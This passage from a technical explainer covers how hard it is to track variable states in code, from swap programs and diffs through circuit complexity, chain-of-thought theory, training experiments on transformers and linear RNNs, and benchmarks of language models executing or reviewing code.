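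| inserted: swap `a`, `b` | 1 2 3 | 2 1 3 | `a`, `b` |
| unchanged: swap `b`, `c` | 1 3 2 | 2 3 1 | `a`, `c` |
| inserted: swap `a`, `c` | 1 3 2 | 1 3 2 | none |

Swapping `a` and `b` back, which looks like the obvious way to undo the first insertion, would give 3, 2, 1 instead.

With only one line between them, the two insertions share a hunk, so the reviewer sees everything that matters. That changes when the unchanged code is long:

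```
@@ -1,4 +1,5 @@
 a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
+a, b = b, a
 c, d = d, c
 b, e = e, b
 a, c = c, a
@@ -999,4 +1000,5 @@
 d, e = e, d
 a, b = b, a
 b, c = c, b
+a, b = b, a
 print(a, b, c, d, e)
```

If the old file contains 1,000 swaps between its first and last lines, this diff shows only six of them. The edit is safe exactly when the 1,000 swaps together leave the original values of `a` and `b` in those two variables, in either order. Only 12 of the 120 possible permutations do this. A reader can't tell from the diff alone whether the edit is safe, because that depends on the 994 swaps it omits.

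The full file supplies the missing information, but deciding whether an edit preserves behaviour is still computationally hard, as a short derivation from Barrington's construction proves. For any Boolean formula, let M be its swap code, and suppose an edit inserts `a, b = b, a` both before and after M. If the formula is false, M does nothing and the two insertions cancel. If it is true, M is a five-place cycle and the insertions don't cancel, because such a cycle can't carry a pair of places to itself without either fixing both or exchanging them, and it does neither. The edit therefore preserves behaviour exactly when the formula is false.

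Deciding whether a two-hunk edit preserves behaviour is therefore NC1-hard in the length of the unchanged code between the hunks. The inserted lines are the same for every formula, so the difficulty comes entirely from code the edit doesn't change. The problem is also in NC1, since merging swaps in pairs gives the product of the swaps in each version. Code above the first hunk or below the second cancels, as before.

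Running both versions of swap code once, with a different starting value in each variable, is enough to compare them for all inputs, because swaps move values without inspecting them. One run is generally not enough for code that computes with its values. Deciding whether two pieces of `and`, `or` and `not` code agree on every input is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a formula is never true.

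### Writing the states down

A state reveal is a print, assertion or comment that shows the values of some variables partway through the code. The four-swap program with a reveal on every line is:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5   # 12345
a, b = b, a                     # 21345
b, c = c, b                     # 23145
c, e = e, c                     # 23541
a, d = d, a                     # 43521
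```

Checking a line requires only its comment, the comment above it and the swap. A circuit can do all the checks in parallel and combine the results with one AND gate, so verifying the whole list is in AC0. The first wrong state in a list would follow a correct one and fail its check, so if every check passes, the last state is right. The list is therefore a certificate, a text that proves the answer to anyone who checks it.

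A certificate for a two-hunk edit can be even shorter. It needs only the last column of the earlier table, which gives the two variables whose values differ between the old and new runs. Alternatively, revealing one state at the right point in the old run can be enough. If the state just before the second insertion was 35142, the original values of `a` and `b` had moved to `c` and `e`, so the second insertion must swap `c` and `e`.

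Edits also make reveals outdated. After the first insertion, every full-state comment before the second insertion is wrong in two places. Correcting these comments would add 1,000 otherwise unchanged lines to the diff. Leaving them alone would give the reviewer false information, whereas an outdated assertion would at least fail when the code runs.

Certificates also work for pointer code. If the certificate records every change to a variable or field, checking `r = x.sel` means looking up the current value of `x` and then the `sel` field of that object. Each line needs a fixed number of lookups, so checking is in AC0, even though tracking the values without a certificate is P-complete.

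### How much text the reveals take

A full state for five variables takes five digits. Recording the full state on each of m lines takes m·v values for v variables, or 100,000 values for 1,000 lines and 100 variables. Recording only the changes takes fewer values. A swap changes two variables, so 1,000 swaps need 2,000 values, however many variables there are. The reader can then find a variable's current value in the last comment that mentions it.

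In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) use a similar log for text that a model writes for itself. Each entry gives both the old and the new value, as in `b: 1 -> 0`, so the model can find the current value by counting. If the initial value counts as a change, the current value is the one that `b` has changed to more often than it has changed from. The model then doesn't have to find the last entry, which transformers have trouble learning to do on longer inputs.

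Writing down each new value takes more space when the values grow. If code alternates between `x += y` and `y += x`, with both variables starting at 1, the numbers grow like the Fibonacci sequence and reach about 209 digits after 1,000 lines. Writing them all down takes about 100,000 digits. Checking each one is still an AC0 problem, because it only requires adding two numbers.

Reveals can also be less frequent. If the code shows its state every k lines, a circuit can check all the blocks at once, merging the swaps within each block in pairs. For 1,024 swaps of five variables:

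| Lines per reveal | States written | Digits | Rounds of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 0 |
| 8 | 128 | 640 | 3 |
| 32 | 32 | 160 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Placing one reveal every eight lines cuts the text by seven eighths and adds three rounds. A reader who trusts the reveals only has to track the lines after the most recent reveal.

Checking stays in AC0 for any fixed k, and even if k grows like log m, where m is the length of the code. A circuit can try every sequence of states within a block in parallel and keep the one whose steps are all correct. For k = log₂ m, there are about 120^(log₂ m) sequences, or m^6.9. This is polynomial, but for 1,024 lines it is about 6 × 10²⁰, so the circuit would be too large to build in practice. Splitting blocks into smaller blocks extends the method to gaps of any fixed power of log m.

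In a program of m lines, reveals √m lines apart are too sparse to remove the difficulty. Any swap program of k lines can be extended to k² lines by putting k² − k lines of `pass` in front of it, with a reveal after every k lines of `pass`. The reveals all show the initial state, because the last one comes just before the swap program starts. Finding the final state is therefore as hard as before, and the extended program is only polynomially longer than the original.

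A reveal can also be partial. Suppose each line's comment names only the variable that holds the value 1, leaving the other four values to be tracked among the four remaining variables. Renumbering those variables on each line reduces the rest of the problem to the word problem of S4, which is in ACC0. Naming one variable per line is therefore enough to make five-variable tracking no longer NC1-complete, unless ACC0 and NC1 are equal.

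### When a model writes the states itself

Chain of thought lets a model write out variable values that the code doesn't show. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that when a transformer computes a state in its upper layers, the lower layers at later positions can't access it. Once the model writes the state as a token, the lower layers can access it, and the next update can use the model's full depth again. According to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), models usually read a single event correctly but have difficulty composing many events. If the model writes out every state, each forward pass has to handle only one event.

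*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states through n updates by writing n + 1 steps. At each step, the model reads the state it has just written, finds the next update in the input, looks up the new state and writes it. The last step gives the answer. For code that swaps five variables, about one written state per line is therefore enough.

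The hard part of the proof is finding the right update. Attention computes averages, so the model knows a count x at position i only as the fraction x/i, and the denominator is different at every position. The proof uses the vector

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y), scaled to length 1.

Scaling removes the common denominator, so φ(x/i, 1/i) is the same as φ(x, 1) for every i. The inner product of φ(x, 1) and φ(z, 1) is 1 when x = z and less than 1 otherwise. The model can therefore use attention to look up an update by its number.

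The same technique lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Each written step records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. Merrill and Sabharwal call these records "diffs" to the tape. To find out what a cell contains, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get the current position, then looks for the last record of a write there. These are the line-offset and last-write problems from earlier sections. Simulating t steps of the machine takes t written steps, plus the length of the output. With polynomially many written steps, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P.

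*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result for circuits. A transformer with constant precision can evaluate a circuit of T gates by writing one gate value per step, for about T steps. It can therefore evaluate the two-field pointer code from the section on aliases in a number of written steps proportional to the code's length, although no known circuit of small depth can do so. In this construction, the model's position vectors contain the description of the circuit, so inputs of different lengths may need different models. The written values matter as well as the extra steps. Li and colleagues use the theorem to explain an earlier experiment in which writing a row of dots did no better than answering directly.

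### Fewer steps than lines

Letting a model write about log n steps adds very little to what it can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal showed only that such models stay within L. Li and colleagues lowered this upper bound to TC0 for models that use fixed-point numbers, by the same method that worked for gaps of log m lines. There are only polynomially many texts of that length, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would write. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a logarithmic number of steps is not enough to track swaps of five variables.

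Slightly fewer than n written steps can be enough. Li and colleagues prove that each written step can carry out any TC0 computation if the model's vectors may grow polynomially with n. One step could then cover a block whose length is a fixed power of log n, so n divided by that power would be enough steps, up to a constant factor. The vectors would be absurdly large, like the circuits for long gaps.

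*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rules out such savings for transformers in which each attention head reads only one position. A yes/no problem with finitely many states either is in AC0 and needs no written steps, or needs a number of steps that grows in proportion to the input's length. Tracking swaps of just two variables falls into the second group.

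Their proof fixes part of the input so that the attention heads keep attending to the fixed positions. Each written token then depends on only a few of the remaining input bits. If the text is much shorter than the input, fixing those bits too determines the whole text and the answer while most of the input is still free. But a string's parity isn't determined until every bit is fixed. In this model, the gap between written states can therefore be a fixed number of lines but can't keep growing. Real transformers can spread their attention over many positions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Still, the small models that Amiri and colleagues trained on parity worked only with gaps of up to about three.

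### What the theory leaves out

Writing states is slower than checking them because each step needs its own forward pass and can't start until the previous one has finished. Since every pass attends to all the earlier text, the total work grows with the square of the text's length. A model that receives the states can in principle check them in one pass, because each check is local and, as Amiri and colleagues note, a single attention head can compute the AND of all the results.

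Small error rates also compound. If each written state has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, all 1,000 states of a long program are right only 37% of the time. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming ideal weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions don't show that a transformer can learn to use its steps well.

Later work shows that learning is an obstacle. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can teach a one-layer transformer to track states by writing them down. This ability carries over well to longer inputs when exactly one update leads from any state to any other, as when adding hours on a clock, but poorly when a group of permutations moves a single item around. In that case, many updates can have the same effect on the item. With five variables, for example, 24 of the 120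 permutations move the contents of `b` to `e`.

Kraus and colleagues prove a more general limit for an idealised model of training. If the model writes with a fixed set of symbols, the yes/no problems on which its chain of thought is guaranteed to keep working for longer inputs all lie in TC0, so writing out states does not extend that guarantee past the original bound. The limit disappears if each position in the input has its own label and the model uses those labels to log value changes. A model can then learn to simulate any Turing machine, writing a text whose length is proportional to the machine's running time. No real model has infinitely many labels, but Kraus and colleagues point out that a fixed maximum input length requires only finitely many. Line numbers could serve as these labels for code if the model has learned to handle numbers as large as the file needs.

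## Training experiments on permutations written as code

The results so far describe what a network could compute with ideal weights. Several research groups have trained networks on the permutation problem to find out whether ordinary training leads to such weights.

### Depth and sequence length

Merrill and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the word problems of three groups with 60 elements each. The groups are A5, the solvable group compared with it earlier, and addition modulo 60, which is like adding minutes on a clock and doesn't depend on the order of the updates. Because the groups are the same size, any difference in difficulty comes from how their elements multiply.

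Each element was a single token, and after every token the network had to output the product of the elements so far. For each sequence length, Merrill and colleagues recorded the fewest layers a network needed to get more than 90% of test sequences completely right.

Besides a transformer, they trained a simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and applies a nonlinear function to its state at each step. The other three networks were state-space models, whose state changes by a linear rule:

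hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ,

where hᵢ is the state after token i and xᵢ is the vector for that token. In the model called S4, which only shares its name with the group, the matrix A is the same at every step. In Mamba it depends on the token but is diagonal. In IDS4, which Merrill and colleagues designed for the comparison, the token can set the whole matrix, so each permutation can have its own permutation matrix.

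The recurrent network and IDS4 needed only one layer for all three groups, at every length tested. The transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the A5 sequences got longer, as the theory predicts if TC0 and NC1 differ. But they also needed more layers for longer sequences of the solvable group, whose word problem is in TC0. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these networks either can't express the constant-depth method or can express it but don't learn it in training. In both cases, a growing need for layers isn't enough to show that a problem is NC1-hard.

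The recurrent network trains slowly on long inputs because its nonlinear function forces it to compute the steps one after another. IDS4 avoids this because its matrices can be multiplied in pairs, like the swaps in earlier sections.

### Two methods that trained transformers use

Li and colleagues looked inside trained transformers for the pairwise merging method described earlier. For each of S3 and S5, they generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and used 90% for training. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model already trained on ordinary text. The model had to give the current state after every permutation.

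They considered four methods that a transformer might use, each of which would leave different traces in the layers:

| Method | What the network has worked out after l layers |
|---|---|
| One step at a time | The states after the first l or so permutations |
| Constant depth (known for S3 only) | All states, once l reaches a fixed number |
| Merging in pairs | The states after the first 2^l or so permutations |
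| Parity first, then merging | The parity of every state early on, and the rest as in merging |

In code with one swap per line, the parity of the state depends on whether the number of lines so far is even or odd. With arbitrary permutations, it depends on whether the number of odd permutations so far is even or odd. Counting is therefore enough to find the parity, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible states. Determining which of the other 60 is correct is still hard, because the word problem of A5, the group of even permutations of five elements, is NC1-complete.

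Li and colleagues first used patching to tell the methods apart. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. During the second run, they replaced the model's internal vectors at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some position, with the vectors from the first run. If this restored the first run's answer, the model was still using information about the first permutation from those positions. With pairwise merging, the stretch they had to replace should roughly double in length from one layer to the next, and they found that it did.

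The researchers also trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict the state or its parity from a layer's vectors. In every model, the accuracy for the state rose roughly exponentially with depth. In some models, however, a probe could predict the parity several layers before the state. At about the second layer, such models trained on S3 gave the right state a probability of one third. This is the probability expected if a model has computed only the parity, since S3 has three even and three odd permutations.

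These models also had attention heads that attended mainly to odd permutations. One head in a parity-first model of S5 attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones at 84% of the sequence lengths tested. In the S5 model that used only merging, the highest figure for any head was 6%.

The evidence therefore suggests that some models use merging and others use parity-first merging. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step tracking, or of the constant-depth method for S3, although a transformer could in principle use it. They point out that a model using a method must show these traces, but the traces don't prove that it uses the method, and the real computation may be messier.

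The order of the training data alone can determine which method a model learns. GPT-2 models split about evenly between plain merging and the parity-first method. Pythia models usually learned plain merging if they had first been trained on text, and the parity-first method otherwise. Model size made little difference, though some models had more than 700 million parameters. First training a model to predict parity pushed it towards the parity-first method, while training it on artificial documents made up of S3 elements, with recurring topics, pushed it towards plain merging.

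Models with plain merging tended to handle longer inputs better, but both kinds were perfectly accurate only up to a length close to the 100 permutations used in training, after which accuracy fell steeply. Models with the parity-first method got the parity right on somewhat longer inputs than the state. In a separate test, GPT-2 models trained on gradually longer sequences all learned to handle 25 permutations. At that point, only the ones with plain merging could also handle 50.

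The model's depth doesn't explain these failures. Pythia-160M has 12 layers, and 12 rounds of doubling would cover 4,096 permutations. The model learned a version of the method that works only at the lengths it saw in training, although its architecture allows longer ones.

### Python sessions with occasional prints

Li and colleagues, like Merrill and colleagues, gave their models the correct state after every single update. Language models normally learn by predicting the next token of a text, and code rarely states the values of its variables. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, bring the task closer to that situation by writing permutations as interactive Python sessions. The four-swap program from earlier could become:

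```
>>> a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
>>> a, b = b, a
>>> b, c = c, b
>>> print(b)
3
>>> c, e = e, c
>>> a, d = d, a
>>> print(a)
4
```

The reveal spacing is the number of commands from one print to the next, here 2. Since the swaps are random, only the printed values can train the network to track the variables. The prints show only part of the state, because printing the full state would let the network ignore everything above it.

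When prints are frequent, the network doesn't have to track much. To predict what `print(a)` will show, it can trace the value in `a` back to the last print that showed it. If each print shows one of five variables at random, this means tracing back through about 5 commands on average at a spacing of 1, and about 20 at a spacing of 4.

Siems and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a pretrained transformer with 0.6 billion parameters, on sessions of 64 commands with five variables and spacings from 1 to 4. When each command swapped two variables, the model learned the task if prints were frequent, but its accuracy fell rapidly as they became rarer. When each command rearranged all five variables, it didn't learn the task. The paper's conclusion that transformers fail even with frequent prints is right for full permutations but too strong for swaps.

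The next experiment used three networks trained from scratch, each with about 280 million parameters and 18 layers. One was a transformer, and two were versions of DeltaNet, a recurrent network with a linear update rule. Training used full permutations and had four stages of 15,000 sessions each. Sessions in the first stage had 8 commands with a print after each one, and those in the last had 64 commands with a print after every eighth.

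The test sessions had 128 commands and a spacing of 16, both twice the largest values in training. Over five training runs, only the version of DeltaNet whose update matrices can have eigenvalues from −1 to 1 learned the task reliably, and it kept working on longer sessions. The transformer and the DeltaNet version limited to eigenvalues from 0 to 1 did not learn it.

The transformer had 18 layers, and merging 128 commands in pairs takes seven rounds, so its failure doesn't show that it can't represent the solution. Li and colleagues also successfully trained transformers on sequences of 100 permutations from the same group, but with far more feedback. Their training set has 900,000 sequences with 100 labels each, or 90 million labels, while the Python experiment has eight prints per session, or 480,000 across its four stages. DeltaNet learned tracking from this small amount of sparse feedback,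 and a transformer of the same size did not learn it from the same data. How a transformer would do with a hundred times more sessions, or a thousand times more parameters, is still unknown.

### Why DeltaNet needs negative eigenvalues

DeltaNet's state is a matrix H, and its update for each token is

Hᵢ = (I − βkkᵀ)Hᵢ₋₁ + βkvᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The network computes the number β, the vector k of length 1 and the vector v from the current token. The update removes a share β of whatever H stores in the direction k, then writes β times v there. The matrix in brackets multiplies vectors in the direction k by 1 − β and leaves vectors at right angles to k alone, so its eigenvalues are 1 − β and 1.

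Suppose each row of H stores the value of one variable. To assign a constant to `a`, as in `a = 5`, the network can set β to 1, point k at the row for `a` and put the constant in v. This clears the row and writes the new value.

For a swap of `a` and `b`, k has to point along the difference between the two rows, so k = (1, −1)/√2, and v is zero. The update then multiplies the difference between the values by 1 − β and leaves their sum unchanged. If `a` holds 1 and `b` holds 2, the results are:

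| β | Eigenvalue 1 − β | New `a` | New `b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

A swap reverses the sign of the difference between two values, so it needs an eigenvalue of −1. The original DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, which can shrink the difference but never reverse it. Letting β go up to 2 allows the same formula to perform an exact swap. The rule doesn't depend on the length of the session, which explains how DeltaNet can handle sequences far longer than those it was trained on, as long as it computes the right β and k for each command.

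Rearranging five variables can take four swaps, and the formula performs one swap per token. A Python command spans several tokens, so a single layer has enough tokens to perform all four, though Siems and colleagues don't establish how the trained network distributes the swaps.

Siems and colleagues also looked for the swaps inside the model. On sessions of 512 commands, one attention head, the third in layer 12, consistently set β close to 2. Its k vectors also occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. That fits the calculation above, because the differences between five rows span only four dimensions. Gradually limiting this head to eigenvalues between 0 and 1 sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in layer 12 had no effect. They conclude that this head alone makes state tracking possible. Because they report results only for layer 12, the intervention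 supports only the weaker claim that the head is necessary.

The experiments cover only permutations, and ordinary copies are harder for DeltaNet's update rule. For example, one state might have 0 in both `a` and `b`, and another might have 0 in `a` and 1 in `b`. After `a = b`, the two states differ in both variables instead of one, so they are further apart. DeltaNet's updates can never move two states further apart, because no eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1. So if the state stores one row per variable, no series of updates can carry out a copy. A network with many layers may get round this by storing the values differently, but success on swaps doesn't guarantee success on code full of lines like `x = y`.

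### Other recurrent networks

Several newer designs extend the same idea. DeltaProduct, also from Siems and others, applies several of these updates per token. An earlier study found that a single layer with two updates per token learned the word problem of the group S4, again by using negative eigenvalues. RWKV-7, another linear recurrent network, has a more flexible update rule. Mark Schöne and colleagues instead repeat a linear recurrent layer until its output settles, which also makes permutation tracking possible. Other researchers are trying to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel, which would remove their main disadvantage.

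According to Siems and colleagues, success on such synthetic tasks has so far brought only modest gains in language model evaluations. One reason may be that ordinary text seldom requires a model to follow a long series of exact updates. Another, which they examine in detail, is that real code doesn't always show which update took place.

### When the code hides which update happened

In the Python sessions, every swap is visible and certain to happen. In real code, a swap may depend on something the reader can't see:

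```
if random() < 0.5:
    b, c = c, b
```

The same problem arises when a branch depends on a file, a network request or an argument from outside the visible code. Siems and colleagues mention two other sources of uncertainty. A model may skip a loop that takes a lot of computation and only estimate its effect, or it may have to work backwards from an output that several inputs could have produced.

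A reader in this position can keep a probability for each possible state. A hidden update spreads the probabilities out. A print then rules out the states inconsistent with it, and the remaining probabilities have to be scaled up so that they add to 1 again. This scaling divides by a number that depends on the current probabilities, so a linear update can't do it. The network can postpone the division until it produces an output, but the stored numbers keep shrinking until then.

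Suppose `a`, `b` and `c` start with 1, 2 and 3, and the network stores the probability of each variable holding each value. The hidden swap above changes the entry for "`c` holds 3" from 1 to 0.5. If a print then shows that `b` holds 2, the network can reset the entry for "`b` holds 2" to 1. The entry for "`c` holds 3" stays at 0.5, because the print establishes that fact only by elimination. Another hidden swap and print reduce it to 0.25. After 100 rounds it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, though the true probability after each print is 1, and eventually it rounds to zero.

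Storing the probability of each of the 120 complete states is worse. A print showing that `a` holds 1 is consistent with 24 of them, and which of these to scale up depends on the earlier history.

A second weakness of keeping a separate probability for every variable is that it loses the connections between variables. If one hidden condition controls both a swap of `a` and `b` and a swap of `c` and `d`, printing `a` also reveals what happened to `c`, but separate probabilities don't record this. The pointer analysis that kept separate lists of targets for `p` and `q` lost information in the same way.

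Frequent prints prevent the shrinking if they regularly cover every combination of variable and value, and a print of the full state removes it. A nonlinear recurrent network can rescale after every step. Siems and colleagues present these examples as strong evidence that linear networks have a basic difficulty with hidden updates. Their argument covers only the two ways of storing probabilities that they analyse. They report no training runs for this case, so it isn't clear how much the problem affects trained networks.

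### Training models to write out the swaps

Transformers can also track swaps through chain of thought, but how well this works on longer inputs depends on the format of the text. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers, with six layers and 25 million parameters, to solve swap problems by writing out intermediate steps. Each problem assigned five objects to the variables A to E and listed a series of swaps. They trained the models on problems with up to 30 or 50 swaps and tested them on problems up to twice as long.

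In the simplest format, the model writes all five values after every swap. This is essentially the method that provably works with ideal weights, but the trained models did not extend it to longer problems.

A second format gives each swap in the problem its own label, or signpost, so the model can find the next swap by matching a label instead of keeping track of its position in the list. Kraus and colleagues shuffled most of the training problems so that the models had to rely on the labels. They also started the numbering at a random point, so that even short problems gave the models practice with high-numbered labels. With signposts, models generalised to about 1.7 times their training length, which is 51 swaps for a training limit of 30.

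The third format, which generalised furthest, keeps the signposts but replaces the full states with the value-change log described earlier. In a simpler version with only two kinds of object, models with signposts alone mostly failed on long problems because they updated the state incorrectly, and the log corrected this.

These results show what models can achieve with careful training more than what they usually achieve. Kraus and colleagues gave extra weight to errors on labels and variable names because the models otherwise had trouble learning these tokens. They reported only the three best training runs for each format, selected using problems that included the longer lengths. The best format was tested only up to twice the training length, so it's too early to say that the models have learned a method that works at any length.

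The same formats help larger models with no special training. Kraus and colleagues gave five worked examples to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion), then tested them on problems with 10 to 30 swaps. Using ordinary numbers as signposts generally improved accuracy, especially on the longer problems. Without them, the models sometimes did worse than guessing because they stopped following the instructions.

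In another test, the same models read code in which every line assigned a constant, and had to give the final values without writing intermediate steps. This is the last-write problem, which is in AC0. Adding comments such as `# node_b: 1 -> 0` clearly improved the accuracy of all three models. Each line already contained the new value, so the comments added only the old one. The models evidently had trouble finding the last assignment to a variable, even though no value depended on another.

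## Tests of language models on running code and applying patches

The networks in the last section learned to track state from data written for that purpose. For code review, most people use a model already trained on general text and code. Researchers have tested how well such models track the run-time values of variables and the text of files.

### A model that writes down every state

A code world model is a language model that learns to simulate programs. Jade Copet and colleagues released one called CWM in 2025, after training it on records of real Python runs. These records alternate between lines of code and snapshots of all the variables, with two dots for any value that hasn't changed. To simulate a new program, CWM writes a chain of thought in the same format, giving a state, the next line to run, the state after it, and so on.

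In *Debugging code world models*, Babak Rahmani tested CWM on five-variable permutations, using the Python form that Siems and colleagues devised. The variables start with small integers, and each later line rearranges all five at once, as in `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. The programs have 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 such lines.

CWM's accuracy falls as programs get longer and collapses beyond 64 lines. The depth of a forward pass doesn't explain this, because a transformer with ideal weights could trace the programs correctly by writing out one state per line.

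Rahmani found that the failures usually began with a wrong command, not a wrong state. For example, if `a`, `b` and `c` hold 6, 8 and 6, and the next line is `a, b, c = b, a, c`, the right result is 8, 6, 6. If the model instead writes `a, b, c = c, a, b`, followed by 6, 6, 8, the values are correct for the line it wrote, but that line isn't in the program. Every later state builds on this one, so the final answer will almost certainly be wrong.

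To test this explanation, Rahmani ran CWM again, supplying the correct command at every step (teacher forcing) so that the model predicted only the states. Accuracy at 128 lines was now 90%. If CWM kept building on its own earlier states, and its errors were independent and never cancelled, only about one update in 1,200 was wrong. Since only the commands had changed between runs, wrong commands must have caused most of the collapse. The paper also claims that such models can track state for hundreds of steps, but its longest test had 128 steps.

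In straight-line code, the next command is the next line of the prompt, so a wrong command is a copying error. To copy the right line, the model must track its position among 128 lines that all begin with `a, b, c, d, e =`. Transformers often copy by searching for the text they have just written and repeating what followed it, which works badly when lines recur. Five variables have only 120 permutations, so in a random program of 128 lines, any given line has about a 65% chance of appearing somewhere else. With 8 lines, the chance is 6%.

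Rahmani didn't test whether repeated lines cause the errors, but that explanation would fit the experiments by Kraus and colleagues, whose models handled longer problems when every swap had its own label. Finding the right update was also the hard part of the proof that chain of thought is enough.

Rahmani gave the same programs to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and its accuracy also fell with length. Rahmani told GPT-5 to trace the code step by step but to reply with only the five final values. This result is harder to interpret because Rahmani doesn't report the model's reasoning setting. The test would come close to measuring a single forward pass if hidden reasoning was at its minimum, but would measure a chain of thought in an unknown format if it was set higher.

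### Real functions, strings and long traces

CWM does well on short, realistic programs. It predicted the right output for 85.0% of the 800 Python functions in the CruxEval-O benchmark and for 91.4% of 723 samples from HumanEval, another standard benchmark.

Some failures occurred because writing out every state made the trace too long. Rahmani limited traces to 8,000 tokens, which cut off 0.8% of them on CruxEval-O and 4.1% on HumanEval. Typical causes were nested loops and loops over long strings, which made these short functions run for many steps.

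Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs in CruxEval-O but 73% of the failures. To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. At a depth of five, CWM made no mistakes on numbers, lists, sets and other non-string types, though there were only ten programs for each type. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% at a depth of two to 25% at a depth of five. It computed individual string functions correctly 95.3% of the time on average, so if its errors had been independent, its accuracy at a depth of five would have been about 79%.

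Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The separator `-.` is a single token when it appears alone, but inside `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens, so the model fails to split the text at the separator. No circuit class captures this problem, because in the theory the input is a clean sequence of symbols.

### Four kinds of update at greater length

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) presents StateBench, which sorts state-tracking problems by the algebra of their updates. It also tests frontier reasoning models on inputs of up to tens of thousands of tokens. The code examples in this table belong to the same families as the benchmark's problems but are not taken from it.

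| Family of updates | Example in code | Frontier models on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial (a state never returns once the program leaves it) | A flag that the code can set but never clear | Strong |
| Aperiodic | Assignments of constants | Strong |
| Solvable | Swaps of two, three or four variables | At chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Any finite system | Swaps of five or more variables | At chance by 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

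If TC0 and NC1 differ, the bound on a single forward pass separates the last row from the first three. The models' results instead change between the second row and the third, which is the first row outside AC0. The bound doesn't strictly apply to these models, because they write out their reasoning before they answer.

The rows also differ in how much errors compound, and this may matter more. Every permutation affects the final state, so a model that misreads one update in a thousand has less than a 1% chance of reading 5,000 permutations correctly. The same model will still almost always find the last write to a variable. Occasional misreadings could therefore produce the same pattern even if depth played no role.

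StateBench also presents the same problems in six formats. Pretrained models without special training for the task did much better with some formats than with others. Results from a single prompt format, including those for CWM and GPT-5, may be quite different in another.

### Short programs with one small edit

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, tested a task closer to reviewing a diff. They asked ten models for the output of short programs, then for the output of a slightly edited version of each program. A typical edit replaced `a + b` with `a - b`, `<` with `<=`, `continue` with `break`, or a 1 with a 0. They kept only edits that changed the output for the given input without causing an error.

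Yang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the output of the other version of a program. For an edited program, this means answering as if the edit had never happened, which would be a serious fault in a code reviewer. Older models often did this on familiar code such as sorting and searching. Three reasoning models from early 2025 (QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) almost never did, and nearly all their answers were correct. They did equally well on programs the researchers generated at random from a small list-processing language, which are unlikely to have been in the training data. Their accuracy dropped only slightly on edited solutions to programming contest problems.

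These models were evidently doing more than recognising familiar code. But the test programs were short, so the results are consistent with the failures on long sequences.

When Yang and colleagues showed the models the original and edited versions of a program and let them choose which to run, even the reasoning models tended to pick the original if the program was common. Unedited code seems to be more natural to the models, although the strongest could run either version.

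### Do two pointers refer to the same place?

Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeSense*, took functions from 744 open-source projects in Python, C and Java and recorded the true values as the code ran. They tested 14 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and small open models. The paper classes Claude, GPT-4o mini and Gemini as reasoning models, but their makers hadn't trained them to write long hidden chains of thought. The test also included three small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which do write such reasoning.

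Even short blocks of real code proved difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right value for only 20% of three-statement blocks in Python and for fewer than 10% in C. The paper's example of such a block is a swap:

```
temp = a[i]
a[i] = a[j]
a[j] = temp
```

The list `a` begins 0, 100, 200, `i` is 2 and `j` is 1, so the last line stores 200. Elsewhere, the difficulty often came from a single statement, especially one that did arithmetic or called a library function.

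Other questions covered whole functions. For a given input, the model had to say whether two pointers in C referred to the same address, whether a branch would run, or what a loop would do. Models did best on pointers, somewhat worse on branches and worst on loops. Part of the gap comes from guessing, which is right half the time on the yes/no questions about pointers and branches but almost never on a question about the value after a loop.

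There were also only 49 pointer questions, so guessing by coin flip would usually score between 36% and 64%. A score slightly below 50% on these questions could easily come from guessing, although Roy and colleagues describe some open models' scores below 50% on the yes/no tasks as worse than random guessing.

They believe that models connect statements such as `p = q` with the definition of aliasing in the prompt. This shortcut works if the code contains one such statement and changes neither pointer afterwards. It fails on three lines:

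```
p = q;
q = r;
r = p;
```

If the three pointers start with different addresses, `p` ends up as an alias of `r`, not `q`, so someone who relies only on the first line gets this wrong.

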